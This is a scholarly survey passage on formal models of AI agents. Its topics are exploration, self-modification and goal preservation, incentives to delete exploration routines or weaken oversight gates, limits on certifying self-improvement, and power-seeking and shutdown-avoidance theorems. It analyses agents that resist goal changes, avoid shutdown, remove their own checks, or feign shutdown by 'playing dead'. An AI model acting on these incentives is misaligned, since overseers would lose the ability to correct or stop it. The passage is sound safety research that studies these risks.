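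The conflict disappears in environments where an agent can always recover from its mistakes. Leike and colleagues prove that, under a recoverability assumption and mild conditions on discounting, the gap in average reward per step between a Thompson sampler and the best policy followed from the start tends to zero. The assumption is stronger than it sounds, because under geometric discounting the horizon doesn't grow, so recovery has to become ever faster over time.

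An agent can also get the missing information from someone else. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. When it expects to learn enough, it defers to a mentor, who chooses the action. They prove that in the limit Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. They tested it in a maze where each tile had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq explored until they fell into traps. Mentee earned more reward than all three and more than its mentor, while deferring on about 7% of steps. However, its exploration is only as safe as the mentor, and the rest of the time it acts on its own beliefs, which can still lead it into a trap.

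## Self-modification

A mentor gives an agent new evidence but does not change its code. An agent that could rewrite its own code could change its exploration, beliefs and goals. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all such systems would protect their goals from modification.

The argument starts with the lasting effects of a rewrite. A better learning algorithm improves everything the system does afterward, while a subtle change to its goals makes it behave badly afterward by the standard of its current goals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books and might acquire the goal of burning them, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. The new goal would make it act against its present one, so it has a reason to guard against the change.

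Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to the stored copy of that goal, for example if the agent wants the copy to read zero. An agent might delete part of a goal that takes up a lot of storage and that it never expects to use. Or it might add a desire for revenge and show its rivals the new code to deter them from harming it. Omohundro calls these cases odd, but the third matters a great deal for the theorem that makes the argument precise.

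### Three ways to value a rewrite

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent chooses two things at each step: an action in the world, such as a chess move, and the policy that will choose its next action. It leaves itself unchanged by choosing its current policy again. In a second version of the model, it chooses its next utility function, a rule that scores each history between 0 and 1, and its next self acts optimally for that function. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a policy already specifies what to do after every history. The agent can modify itself in any way at any step. No real system has that much access to itself, but if an agent with full access doesn't modify itself, less access should not be a problem.

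Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its reward depends on making legal moves and winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it values the future, and there are three candidate definitions. Let $u_t$ be the agent's present utility function and $\pi$ the policy it is evaluating. Let $u_{k+1}$ and $\pi_{k+1}$ be the utility function and policy that its action at a later step $k$ would install. The value of that action is

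$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[u_{k+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\right] \\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi}\right] \\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{k+1}}\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects future actions to come from | Response to the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have by then | Its present policy | Sets its utility to 1 |
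| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Whatever policy it has installed by then | Leaves its goal alone |

Theorem 14 in the paper shows that no policy can beat one that always sets a hedonistic agent's utility function to 1, because that policy collects the highest possible score at every step. If the agent's original goal was to win at chess, its moves no longer matter. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its score and stopping anyone from restoring the old goal. Changing the prior would not remove the incentive to self-modify, because a constant utility of 1 gives the same score in every world and the proof therefore uses nothing about the agent's beliefs.

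An ignorant agent sees no difference between two policies that take the same actions in the world but install different successors (Theorem 15), because it doesn't realize that the successor will be the one acting. It may therefore install any successor, including one that plays chess badly, or damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that runs into a rock and breaks its own computer.

Theorem 16 covers realistic agents. If the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then every policy it later installs also acts optimally by the original goal, whatever the environment sends it. The proof works one step at a time:

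1. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act badly after some particular next observation.
2. After that observation, the successor is worth strictly less than the original policy. After every other observation, it is worth at most as much.
3. The agent gives the bad observation a positive probability, so its expected value for this successor is strictly lower.
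4. An optimal agent therefore doesn't install it. The successor it does install acts optimally at the next step, and the same argument applies again.

The realistic chess agent foresees that a successor satisfied with any position would stop trying to win. It judges the change by its present goal, which is to win, so it leaves its utility function alone. It might still tamper with the program that reports the score, but that is a different problem. The theorem allows harmless rewrites, such as one that runs faster and plays the same moves. It also allows a successor that would act badly in situations its own behaviour never leads to.

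*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) had earlier reached a similar conclusion, but assumed that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard's result shows that one optimal policy leaves itself alone, whereas Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes. They point out that Hibbard's statement is true even of ignorant agents, which see every rewrite as a tie and would leave themselves alone if ties always went to the status quo. This safety is fragile because any belief that a rewrite brings some small benefit, however little weight it has, would break the tie.

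### What the theorem asks of the prior

Theorem 16 puts two conditions on the agent's belief. It must have full support, meaning it gives every possible observation a positive probability after every history. It must also be modification-independent, meaning that what happens next in the world depends on the agent's actions in the world and not on how the agent rewrites itself.

Step 3 of the proof uses full support. An agent certain that its opponent would never castle could install a successor that resigns whenever the opponent castles, because it would expect to lose nothing by doing so. A universal prior avoids such certainties because the class includes, for each observation, an environment that produces it. Strictly speaking, AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure, so one would first have to rescale its probabilities to add up to 1.

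Modification-independence makes the comparison in step 2 fair. Under this condition, the agent faces the same observations with the same probabilities whichever successor it installs, so the successors differ only in how they act.

Neither condition depends on how much weight the prior gives each hypothesis, so goal preservation holds for every prior that meets both, including a dogmatic one. Changing the weights within a density-ratio class cannot break this result, but contaminating the prior can, because it can add a hypothesis in which the world reacts to the agent rewriting itself.

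A universal prior may contain such worlds from the start. If its programs read only the agent's actions in the world, the prior is modification-independent. If they also read which policy the agent has installed, the class includes programs that reward one policy and punish another, and Theorem 16 no longer applies. Everitt and colleagues defend modification-independence as reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. Hibbard assumes something similar, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. But developers read their systems' code, test the systems, and use the results to decide whether to keep running them. Omohundro's third exception also involves an environment that reads the agent's code, since rivals can only be afraid of code that they can see.

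### When an agent accepts a new goal

The following calculation, which is not in the literature, shows how much weight these worlds would need. Suppose the agent earns $v$ if it does not modify itself, and would normally earn a smaller amount $w$ after a certain rewrite, both measured by its present goal. Suppose also that it gives a total weight of $c$ to worlds where the rewrite triggers full reward.

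1. Leaving itself alone is worth $v$ in every world.
2. The rewrite is worth 1 in the worlds that reward it and $w$ in the others, which averages to $c + (1-c)w$.
3. The agent accepts the rewrite if $c + (1-c)w > v$, which means

$$c > \frac{v-w}{1-w}$$

The tolerance $D/(D+G)$ applies here too, with a lead of $D = v - w$ and an advantage of $G = 1 - v$ for the rewrite in worlds that reward it. With $v = 0.7$, a rewrite that would leave the agent with $w = 0.3$ needs a prior weight of $0.4/0.7 = 0.57$ on those worlds. Few sensible priors would put that much weight on worlds that reward one particular change of goal. For $w = 0.69$, the threshold is only $0.01/0.31 = 0.03$.

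A loss that small can still come from a large change of goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent loses less than 0.01 from a rewrite that replaces its goal completely but takes effect only after 459 steps. An agent that would refuse to give up its goal today might agree to give it up later in exchange for a 3% chance of full reward. The loss is also small if a rewrite ruins the agent's behaviour only after a rare observation. If that observation has a probability of one in a million, the agent loses at most a millionth of the total value, and a weight of about 0.0000033 on rewarding worlds is enough to make the rewrite attractive.

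In some worlds, the rewrite may reduce reward instead. If the agent assigns a weight of 0.03 to worlds that give no reward after the rewrite, the threshold for $w = 0.69$ rises from 0.03 to about 0.10. The decision depends on the balance between the two kinds of world, which nobody has worked out for an ordinary universal prior.

The agent can't learn much from experience about the effects of rewriting itself, because worlds that differ only in what happens after a rewrite keep their relative weights until the agent makes that rewrite. An agent could try a lever once and go back, but an agent that changes its goal observes the result with the new goal and no longer has its original reason for trying the change.

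### A bad prior protects itself

An agent could also replace its beliefs. Suppose it has the prior $\xi$ and considers a successor with the prior $\xi'$. The successor would follow a policy $\pi'$ that is best under $\xi'$, but the agent has to judge that policy by its own beliefs. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy under $\xi$, then by definition

$$V_\xi^{\pi'} \le V_\xi^{\pi^*}$$

As long as the world doesn't react to rewrites, an agent of this kind never expects to gain by replacing its prior $\xi$ with another, however bad $\xi$ is. It expects to do equally well if the successor's policy is also optimal under $\xi$, and worse otherwise.

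For example, the lever agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a weight of 0.15 on the generous environment is just below its threshold for trying the uncertain lever. It could install a successor with a weight of 0.17, which would try the lever. Under the agent's own prior, this would lower its expected reward by 0.0028, so it declines. If the environment is in fact generous, the successor would have earned about 0.74 instead of 0.5. The agent's loss from keeping its own prior is then 84 times the expected loss it avoided, even though the two priors are nearly the same.

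An agent with a dogmatic prior resists having that prior repaired much more strongly. A successor without the dogma would soon depart from the favoured policy, so the agent sees the repair as a disaster. It would refuse the repair even if it knew all about dogmatic priors and could prove that it had one.

Hibbard gives a reason not to worry about this. An agent can't use its existing model's forecasts to show that another model of the world is better, but it doesn't need to, because it improves its predictions by learning from its history, without having to rewrite itself. This works well for anything the history bears on, but the history doesn't bear on the agent's doubts about an untried lever or about leaving a favoured policy.

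Adding an exploration scheme, such as Thompson sampling, was one way to overcome such doubts. Everitt and colleagues remark that realistic agents may rewrite themselves to remove it. Exploration schemes typically lower the agent's expected reward, so an agent that judges rewrites by expected reward will expect to gain by deleting them. The lever agent with a weight of 0.15 would delete a routine that forced it to run the trial, because doing so would raise its expected reward by 0.0028. The guarantees for exploring agents assume that the agent keeps following its scheme. Once it can edit the scheme, whether it keeps exploring depends on its prior again.

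The same thing can happen to an agent that is supposed to learn its goal. If new evidence about what people want changes its utility function, a realistic agent with its original utility function will want to stop learning, because it would pursue something else after the change.

### Rewrites with unknown effects

So far the agent has known exactly what each rewrite does. Everitt and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and list relaxing it as an important next step. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the same issue, asking how an agent that is part of the world it acts on can be sure that its changes are helpful and don't alter its goals.

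Suppose an agent that earns $v$ finds a rewrite of its code that should raise this by $g$. It assigns probability $q$ to the rewrite working and expects to earn nothing otherwise. It accepts if $q(v+g) > v$, or $q > v/(v+g)$. For $v = 0.7$ and $g = 0.1$, it has to be more than 87.5% sure. An overconfident agent could ruin its own goals by mistake even if it applies the realistic value function correctly. Theorem 16 does not prevent this, because full support covers what the agent might observe, not what its code might become. Testing the rewrite on a copy would help, although a successor that fails only in rare situations could pass.

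An ignorant agent is the extreme case, since it acts as if it were certain that no rewrite changes its future choices. AIXI, the most famous theoretical agent, belongs in this group, so the best-known theorem on goal preservation does not cover it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as a dualist, meaning that it assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and never expects the game to alter the player.

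AIXI could learn to avoid damage to a machine that behaves very much like itself, because such damage tends to come before low rewards, but its plans would still assume that it went on choosing actions as AIXI after the machine was gone. Changing the prior's weights can't fix this, because no program in the class describes an environment that replaces the agent's policy. A successor that was itself an AIXI would be a further problem, since AIXI's class leaves out any world that contains one.

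Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. It predicts its own actions along with its observations, and assumes that the same kind of program generates both. They test it in a very simple environment that returns the agent's action, 0 or 1, as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct rewards so far falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive number, because it gives some weight to the true environment. The sequences that cause this failure are uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce them, so its actual behaviour remains an open question.

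Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1 lets it learn every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. The outcome therefore depends on how the prior handles the probability that a semimeasure leaves unassigned, a choice most people would regard as a minor technical detail.

Reflective AIXI changes the class of hypotheses instead. Its environments can consult the same reflective oracle as the agent, so the class includes worlds that contain the agent. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, but say it is unclear how such an agent would treat repeated self-improvement, because it has unlimited computing power. It would have no obvious reason to make its code faster.

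### Limits on certifying an improvement

A cautious designer might let a system rewrite itself only after the rewrite is certified as an improvement. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed the strictest version of this rule. A Gödel machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a search for proofs. It rewrites itself when it finds a proof that doing so now has higher expected utility than leaving its code as it is. Leaving the code as it is includes the option to keep searching, so the proof must also show that rewriting now is better than waiting for a better rewrite.

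The prior enters through the axioms. Some of these describe the environment, and Schmidhuber's options range from every computable distribution to the Speed Prior, which gives a low probability to environments that are hard to compute. A proof is only as reliable as the axioms it uses. If the axioms included a dogmatic prior, the machine could prove that removing a useful exploration routine was an improvement, and would then remove the routine. If the axioms only specify a set that contains the true distribution, a proof has to work for every member of the set, so a larger set allows fewer rewrites.

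Some limits also remain whatever axioms the machine uses. By Gödel's theorem, some rewrites are useful even though the machine can never prove that they are. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves more broadly that no automatic gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself, then gives the wrong answer if the gate accepts it and the right answer if the gate rejects it, so the gate is mistaken either way. The same limit applies to gates that use randomness and err at most a third of the time.

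This result does not depend on a prior. Moser and colleagues allow any measure of quality that depends only on a program's behaviour, including its expected reward in an uncertain environment, as long as the measure ranks some computable behaviour above another. The gate would still fail on some program whatever prior was used to calculate that expected reward. However, how often it would fail on the programs that actually come up does depend on their distribution. Moser and colleagues note that the theorem is about the worst case and doesn't prevent useful gates in restricted settings.

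If each test is limited to a fixed number of steps and the number of proposals is capped, a perfect gate is possible for the score within that step limit. But Moser and colleagues show that the true score can still fall. In their construction, a program starts out solving 20 tasks correctly but too slowly for the test. Each update makes one answer fast and another wrong. After ten updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of correct answers has fallen from 20 to 10. This construction doesn't involve a prior either, and it doesn't require anyone to try to fool the gate.

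*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) shows that ten or a thousand computable levels of supervision, each checking the one below, have the same limits as one. A procedure that may keep revising its verdict can settle more questions, but in general no computable rule can determine when it has made its last revision. Stopping after several unchanged scores may be reliable for a restricted family of cases, but arguing that the actual case belongs to that family would reintroduce assumptions much like a prior.

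*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines general intelligence relative to a distribution over tasks, and proves that an agent with limited resources cannot in general certify that it or its successor meets the definition. Changing the distribution changes which agents qualify, but it doesn't give agents a general way to certify themselves.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study a limit that comes from data instead of computability. Their learner sees independent examples from a fixed, unknown distribution and may enlarge the family of rules it chooses from. For example, it might fit polynomials and raise the maximum degree whenever that improves its score. They prove that the learner keeps a guarantee of learning for every distribution exactly when the whole family it could ever reach has bounded capacity. Capacity is the largest number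 of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

This guarantee is designed to hold without a prior, but a learner with a prior can get around the limit. A universal mixture's total error is bounded even though the mixture covers a family with unlimited capacity. However, the bound depends on the prior weight the mixture gives the truth, so no single amount of data is enough for every case. The limit found by Wang and colleagues is therefore the only one in this group that a prior can soften.

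They also propose two gates for accepting a rewrite. It must improve the score on separate test data by a set margin, and it must keep the learner within a family of fixed capacity. With high probability, each accepted rewrite then lowers the true error rate by at least $\tau$. If the error rate starts at 0.30 and the best member of the family has an error rate of 0.10, a $\tau$ of 0.05 allows at most four rewrites.

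The rule works only if the agent cannot rewrite the gates. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent may have an incentive to weaken them, and that anything added to guard the gates would need guarding too. A realistic agent would judge the gates like any other part of its code. It would keep them if, under its own prior, the harm from the bad rewrites they block outweighs the benefit of the good ones they block, and otherwise remove them.

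## Power-seeking

The best-known theorems about power-seeking depend on an outside analyst's prior over what the agent wants, whereas whether an agent keeps its goals depends on the agent's own beliefs.

Alexander Turner and colleagues prove these theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process with finitely many states, knows exactly how the process works, and follows an optimal policy. Its goal is a reward function, which gives every state a reward.

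### Counting goals

In the smallest interesting case, a robot can stop or continue. Stopping turns it off permanently, while continuing lets it choose to stay forever in either the kitchen or the garden. The robot maximizes its average reward over an infinite future, so only the final state matters. If the analyst treats the rewards of the three final states as independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so continuing is optimal with probability 2/3.

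Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over the prior on reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the highest discounted sum of rewards available from $s$ under the reward function $R$, without the usual scaling. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer affect. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The position after continuing has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. (This equals the probability above only by coincidence.) Power also depends on the prior. If the analyst is certain that only the off state carries a reward, that state has the highest power.

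Turner and colleagues wanted a result for every distribution, since nobody picks goals by independent random draws, and they get it from a symmetry in the environment. If we relabel off as kitchen, the one outcome available after stopping becomes one of the two available after continuing, so continuing offers a copy of what stopping offers, plus something more. If a reward function makes stopping best, swapping the rewards of off and kitchen gives a function that makes continuing best, and different functions remain different after the swap. So among all the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards, at least as many make continuing best as make stopping best. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, for example, stopping is best in two of the six arrangements and continuing in four.

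The same argument works for a distribution over reward functions, which one can permute by changing which state gets which rewards. When Turner and colleagues write that power-seeking is optimal for "most" goals, they mean that for every distribution, at least as many of its permutations favour the power-seeking action as disfavour it. They apply this to shutdown, which modellers usually represent as a single state with no way out. An agent that maximizes average reward will tend to avoid shutdown because many other final states are available. In the video game *Pac-Man*, running into a ghost leads to one ending, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

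We can infer little about any particular prior from this result, even though it seems to hold whatever the prior. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that off has the highest reward, and gives the kitchen and the garden 5% each. That prior has three different permutations, and two of them favour continuing, as the theorem requires. But the analyst holds the third, and correctly expects the robot to stop. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that counting permutations gives each one the same weight, although some may be more likely than others. This equal weighting is itself a prior. If we average any distribution over all its permutations, each of the three states is equally likely to have the highest reward (leaving ties aside), so the probability of continuing is again 2/3.

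### How much contamination the majority survives

We can measure how much depends on this symmetry by contaminating it. The calculation is not in the literature. Let the analyst's prior be $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the independent draws plus $\varepsilon$ times any other distribution over reward functions. The contamination could represent, for instance, the chance that the designers managed to build a robot that prefers to be off. In the worst case, all of it goes to goals that favour stopping, so the probability that continuing is best is at least

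$$(1-\varepsilon)\times\frac{2}{3}$$

With two final states reachable by continuing, the probability is at least $2(1-\varepsilon)/3$, which exceeds one half only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4. With $n$ such states, the probability is at least $(1-\varepsilon)\,n/(n+1)$, and a majority is guaranteed only if $\varepsilon$ is below $(n-1)/(2n)$.

| Final states behind continuing | Probability that continuing is best | Contamination at which the majority is no longer certain | Density-ratio factor at which it is no longer certain |
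|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.45 | 10 |
| 99 | 0.990 | 0.495 | 99 |

Going from 2 states to 99 makes the original conclusion look almost certain but only doubles the tolerance, which can never exceed one half. If the analyst thinks it more likely than not that the designers got the goal right, no number of extra options restores the majority. Extra options help much more against changes of odds, where the tolerated factor grows with $n$. But a factor of 99 corresponds to less than 7 bits of program length, and changing the universal machine can easily make a bigger difference.

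A probability above 50% is also a strange standard for safety. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, and much smaller chances would worry most people too. The weaker conclusion that continuing is best with a probability of at least 10% holds for contamination of up to 85% when there are two states, and up to about 90% when there are 99 states.

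### What counts as an option

Counting goals requires first counting states, and the number of states depends on how one divides up the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and from which it never returns. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there. If Dreamland has three states and continuing leads to either the kitchen or the garden, the probability that continuing is best falls from 2/3 to 2/5.

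Thorstad uses this to pose a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, the danger has an easy fix. If they would instead see that its states are much alike and value them about equally, then we can't predict much about what an agent will do from the number of states, and that undermines the original argument about shutdown.

A defender of the theorems can accept that agents would value the Dreamland states equally, but count outcomes that the goal treats differently instead of counting states. Dreamland then counts as one outcome, and the probability returns to 2/3. Turner has answered similar worries by arguing that the agent's design determines which states it distinguishes, so the analyst can't invent states freely. Both replies seem right to me, but they add an assumption to the prior.

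 If the goal treats the kitchen and the garden alike as well, the probability drops to 1/2.

Suppose a chatbot's state is the complete text of the conversation so far. No two conversations lead to the same state, and every reply leaves the same number of possible continuations. If each state's reward is drawn independently, every reply has the same power, and Turner agreed with a critic that such a model has no tendency to seek power. AIXI-style agents also have histories instead of recurring states. If every history in a deterministic environment gets an independent reward, there is no tendency even to avoid shutdown, as long as the actions the agent outputs after shutdown still count as part of the history. The tendency appears only when the goal ignores most of the history.

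Randomness can also break the symmetry. If a ghost in *Pac-Man* moves at random, a player who runs into it is certain to reach a particular ending, but a player who stays alive can't be certain of reaching any particular one. The options available by staying alive then no longer include an exact copy of those available by dying. Turner and colleagues concede that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to meet, and they leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

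Even where the theorems apply, an agent can avoid shutdown without seeking power. Suppose an agent starts in the first of five rooms in a row, where it can stay or move on but never go back, and the last room is shutdown. Staying in the first room keeps every option open. With independent rewards, each room has a one in five chance of being the best. The agent therefore leaves the first room four times in five, giving up power with each step, but it also avoids ending up in the last room four times in five.

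### Simplicity priors over goals

An analyst might break the symmetry between goals by favouring simple ones, in the hope that simple goals are mostly harmless. Turner derived a lower bound that limits this hope. For the robot, the argument goes as follows:

1. Take a program for a goal that makes stopping best.
2. Put a short program in front of it that swaps the rewards of off and kitchen. The result is a program for a goal that makes continuing best.
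3. If the extra code takes $k$ bits, the new goal has at least $2^{-k}$ times the weight of the old one.
4. Different goals remain different after the swap, so one can add up the weights:

$$P(\text{continuing is best}) \ge 2^{-k}\,P(\text{stopping is best})$$

At 10 bits, the factor is 1/1,024. If every goal favours one action or the other, the probability that continuing is best is at least 1/1,025, or about 0.1%. At 20 bits, this lower bound falls to about one in a million.

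Turner first claimed that part of $k$ was a constant independent of the environment, but later corrected this. The code searches the environment for a symmetry to find a suitable swap, so it needs a description of the environment, and the length of that description counts towards $k$. For an environment as complicated as the real world, the guarantee could be practically zero.

Turner also argued that the true probability is probably much higher than the bound, because the proof uses only one permutation and many others would work. In the robot's case, swapping "off" with the garden doubles the guarantee to 0.2%. With 99 final states there are 99 such swaps, but specifying one of them typically takes nearly 7 more bits, which cancels the gain.

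The same steps work in reverse. Swapping rewards can turn a goal that favours the kitchen or the garden into one that favours off, so at 10 bits per swap, stopping is best with a probability of at least 1/2,049. Given both bounds, a preference for simple goals only restricts the probability that continuing is best to between 0.2% and 99.95%.

Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, drew a similarly modest lesson from the bound, that an appeal to simplicity can't replace knowledge of which goals are likely. We may just know that a permuted goal is unlikely. For example, someone who loves books and cares little about food is not equally likely to have the reverse preferences.

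Another participant in the discussion tried to draw a stronger conclusion from the bound by comparing power-seeking goals with goals that match human values. If the simplest goal of all is 20 bits shorter than the simplest one that matches human values, and a swap adds 15 bits, then some power-seeking goal would be 5 bits shorter than any that matches human values and have 32 times the weight. Turner found the conclusion plausible but saw a gap in the argument, because the simplest reward function is probably a constant, which makes every action optimal, and swapping its rewards changes nothing.

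### From perfect planners to trained systems

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the counting argument doesn't require optimality, which real systems lack. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function for training, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from stopping to continuing if permuting can turn any setting that leads to stopping into one that leads to continuing. If $n$ permutations do this without ever producing the same setting twice, then at least $n$ times as many permuted settings lead to continuing as to stopping, where $n$ is 2 for the robot.

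This covers a perfect planner, a procedure that picks a final state at random, and some procedures that learn by trial and error, but not a procedure that stops regardless of its setting.

Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never finds its way out of the first room, so no reward for items elsewhere can make it leave. If an algorithm that can explore three more rooms stays in the first because the key there is worth more than a sword in another room, swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms are generally more retargetable, so the tendency to seek power would grow with capability.

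These results apply to many more kinds of agents but use the same prior, because every permutation still counts equally. Designers don't shuffle rewards at random, and Turner and Tadepalli list an AI that shares human interests as a case where their results aren't concerning.

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. He later described his theorems about optimal policies as technically correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, because a reward function is a tool for adjusting a network during training, not the goal the network ends up with. A footnote in his paper with Tadepalli already makes this point. If this is right, an analyst can't get a prior over goals from a prior over reward functions without also knowing how training on a reward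 function shapes the network's goals.

### When power can rank an agent's options

Tarsney starts from the agent's goals instead of training rewards. The agent faces a finite decision tree and maximizes expected utility, where the utility function assigns a number to each final outcome. The analyst's prior over utility functions must be symmetric, so that swapping outcomes doesn't change it, and regular, so that it rules out no region of possible utility functions. It must also give zero probability to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes.

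A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. An agent has more power when it can bring about a larger set of lotteries. Tarsney makes "larger" precise in four ways. The last column of the table gives the conditions that his proofs use.

| Sense in which X gives more power than Y | What the agent does | Conditions on the prior over goals |
|---|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | Is at least as likely to choose X | None |
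| | Is strictly more likely to choose X | Regular |
| X can improve on Y's lotteries in every direction | Almost certainly chooses X | No indifferent agents |
| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, and more | Is at least as likely to choose X | Symmetric |
| X can improve on a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries in every direction | Is strictly more likely to choose X | Symmetric and regular |

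Results that involve no relabelling barely depend on the prior. For example, if the robot can still switch itself off after continuing, and waiting has no downside, then no goal makes it strictly better to stop now, however much an analyst contaminates the prior. But this result doesn't show that the robot is dangerous, since it could wait a while and then switch itself off without harming anyone. Tarsney also concedes that real choices nearly always close off some options. Most practical comparisons therefore need a relabelling, and so a symmetric prior.

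A symmetric prior doesn't always determine which option more agents will prefer. Suppose there are ten outcomes. Option X lets the agent rule out one of them and get the other nine with equal probability. Option Y lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 while the others have 1/12 each. An agent that is equally happy with every outcome except one gets an expected utility of 1 from X and 11/12 from Y. An agent that cares about only one outcome gets 1/9 from X and 1/4 from Y. A symmetric prior allows both kinds of agent, so which option more agents prefer depends on whether they tend to be satisfied by many outcomes or few. Tarsney proves that, for this reason, no complete ranking of options by power can predict what such agents will choose.

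The results are more informative about absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goal, no other option is strictly better, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. How much an agent would risk for it still depends on its goal. If failure is worth 0 and its favourite outcome is worth 1, an agent that already expects a value of 0.9 will accept up to a 10% risk of failure, while one that expects 0.2 will accept up to 80%. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to predict little in a world of many powerful actors, where nobody comes close to absolute power and pursuing it means giving up a lot.

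Dmitri Gallow has studied agents with randomly chosen desires. According to Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Gallow's results suggest that if we assume little about an AI's designers, we can expect it only to keep its options open, keep its current goals and leave less of the future to chance. Gallow also objects that on some definitions of power, it is trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that even his own simplest results matter, because they imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power.

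### From keeping options open to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that the theorems show at most that agents avoid shutdown and keep options open, while arguments for catastrophic risk depend on agents pursuing power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money is useful for almost any goal, yet few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Gallow adds that disempowering humans might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

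One can reply that avoiding shutdown is dangerous in itself, since it removes the simplest remedy for a system that misbehaves. Tarsney's result on absolute power also partly supports the stronger conclusion, at least for an agent with a good chance of success. But neither reply shows that an agent would accept the resulting harm to humans. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources to the detriment of others.

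Thorstad's deepest objection is to the use of permutations. A person choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her might value these options at 1 and −100. Swapping the two values produces a robber, but that doesn't make the person lucky not to be one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but hardly changes how likely the person is to commit a crime. Thorstad argues that a capable AI with reasonable training is in a similar position.

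The contamination bound gives the same result. If an analyst is 99% sure that training produced a robot that prefers to be off, the guaranteed probability that continuing is best is 0.0067 with two final states and 0.0099 with 99, an increase of only about a third of a percentage point. Still, even at the lower probability, six or seven out of a thousand such robots would be expected to continue.

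The dispute is therefore about how reliable training is. As evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand what people want, but weaker evidence of how a system will act. Turner had argued that an AI might know exactly what we want and still pursue something else. The theorems can't settle the dispute because they don't model training.

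### A known goal in a slightly different environment

An analyst who knows an agent's goal can ask whether its good behaviour carries over to a new environment. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, start with an environment where every policy within some margin of optimal reaches a shutdown state within $N$ steps on average. They measure the distance to another environment by how much rewards and transitions differ. If the new environment is close enough, and none of its non-shutdown states closely resembles a shutdown state, then every policy within half that margin of optimal shuts down within $N+1$ steps on average.

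The condition about resemblance is essential. Gunter and colleagues construct an environment with a state where the agent plays dead. This state looks almost exactly like shutdown, but at each step the agent has a tiny chance of escaping and gets a tiny reward for trying. The environment can be arbitrarily close to the original, yet no near-optimal policy in it ever shuts down. As with contamination, a very small change can do great damage if it adds a new possibility.

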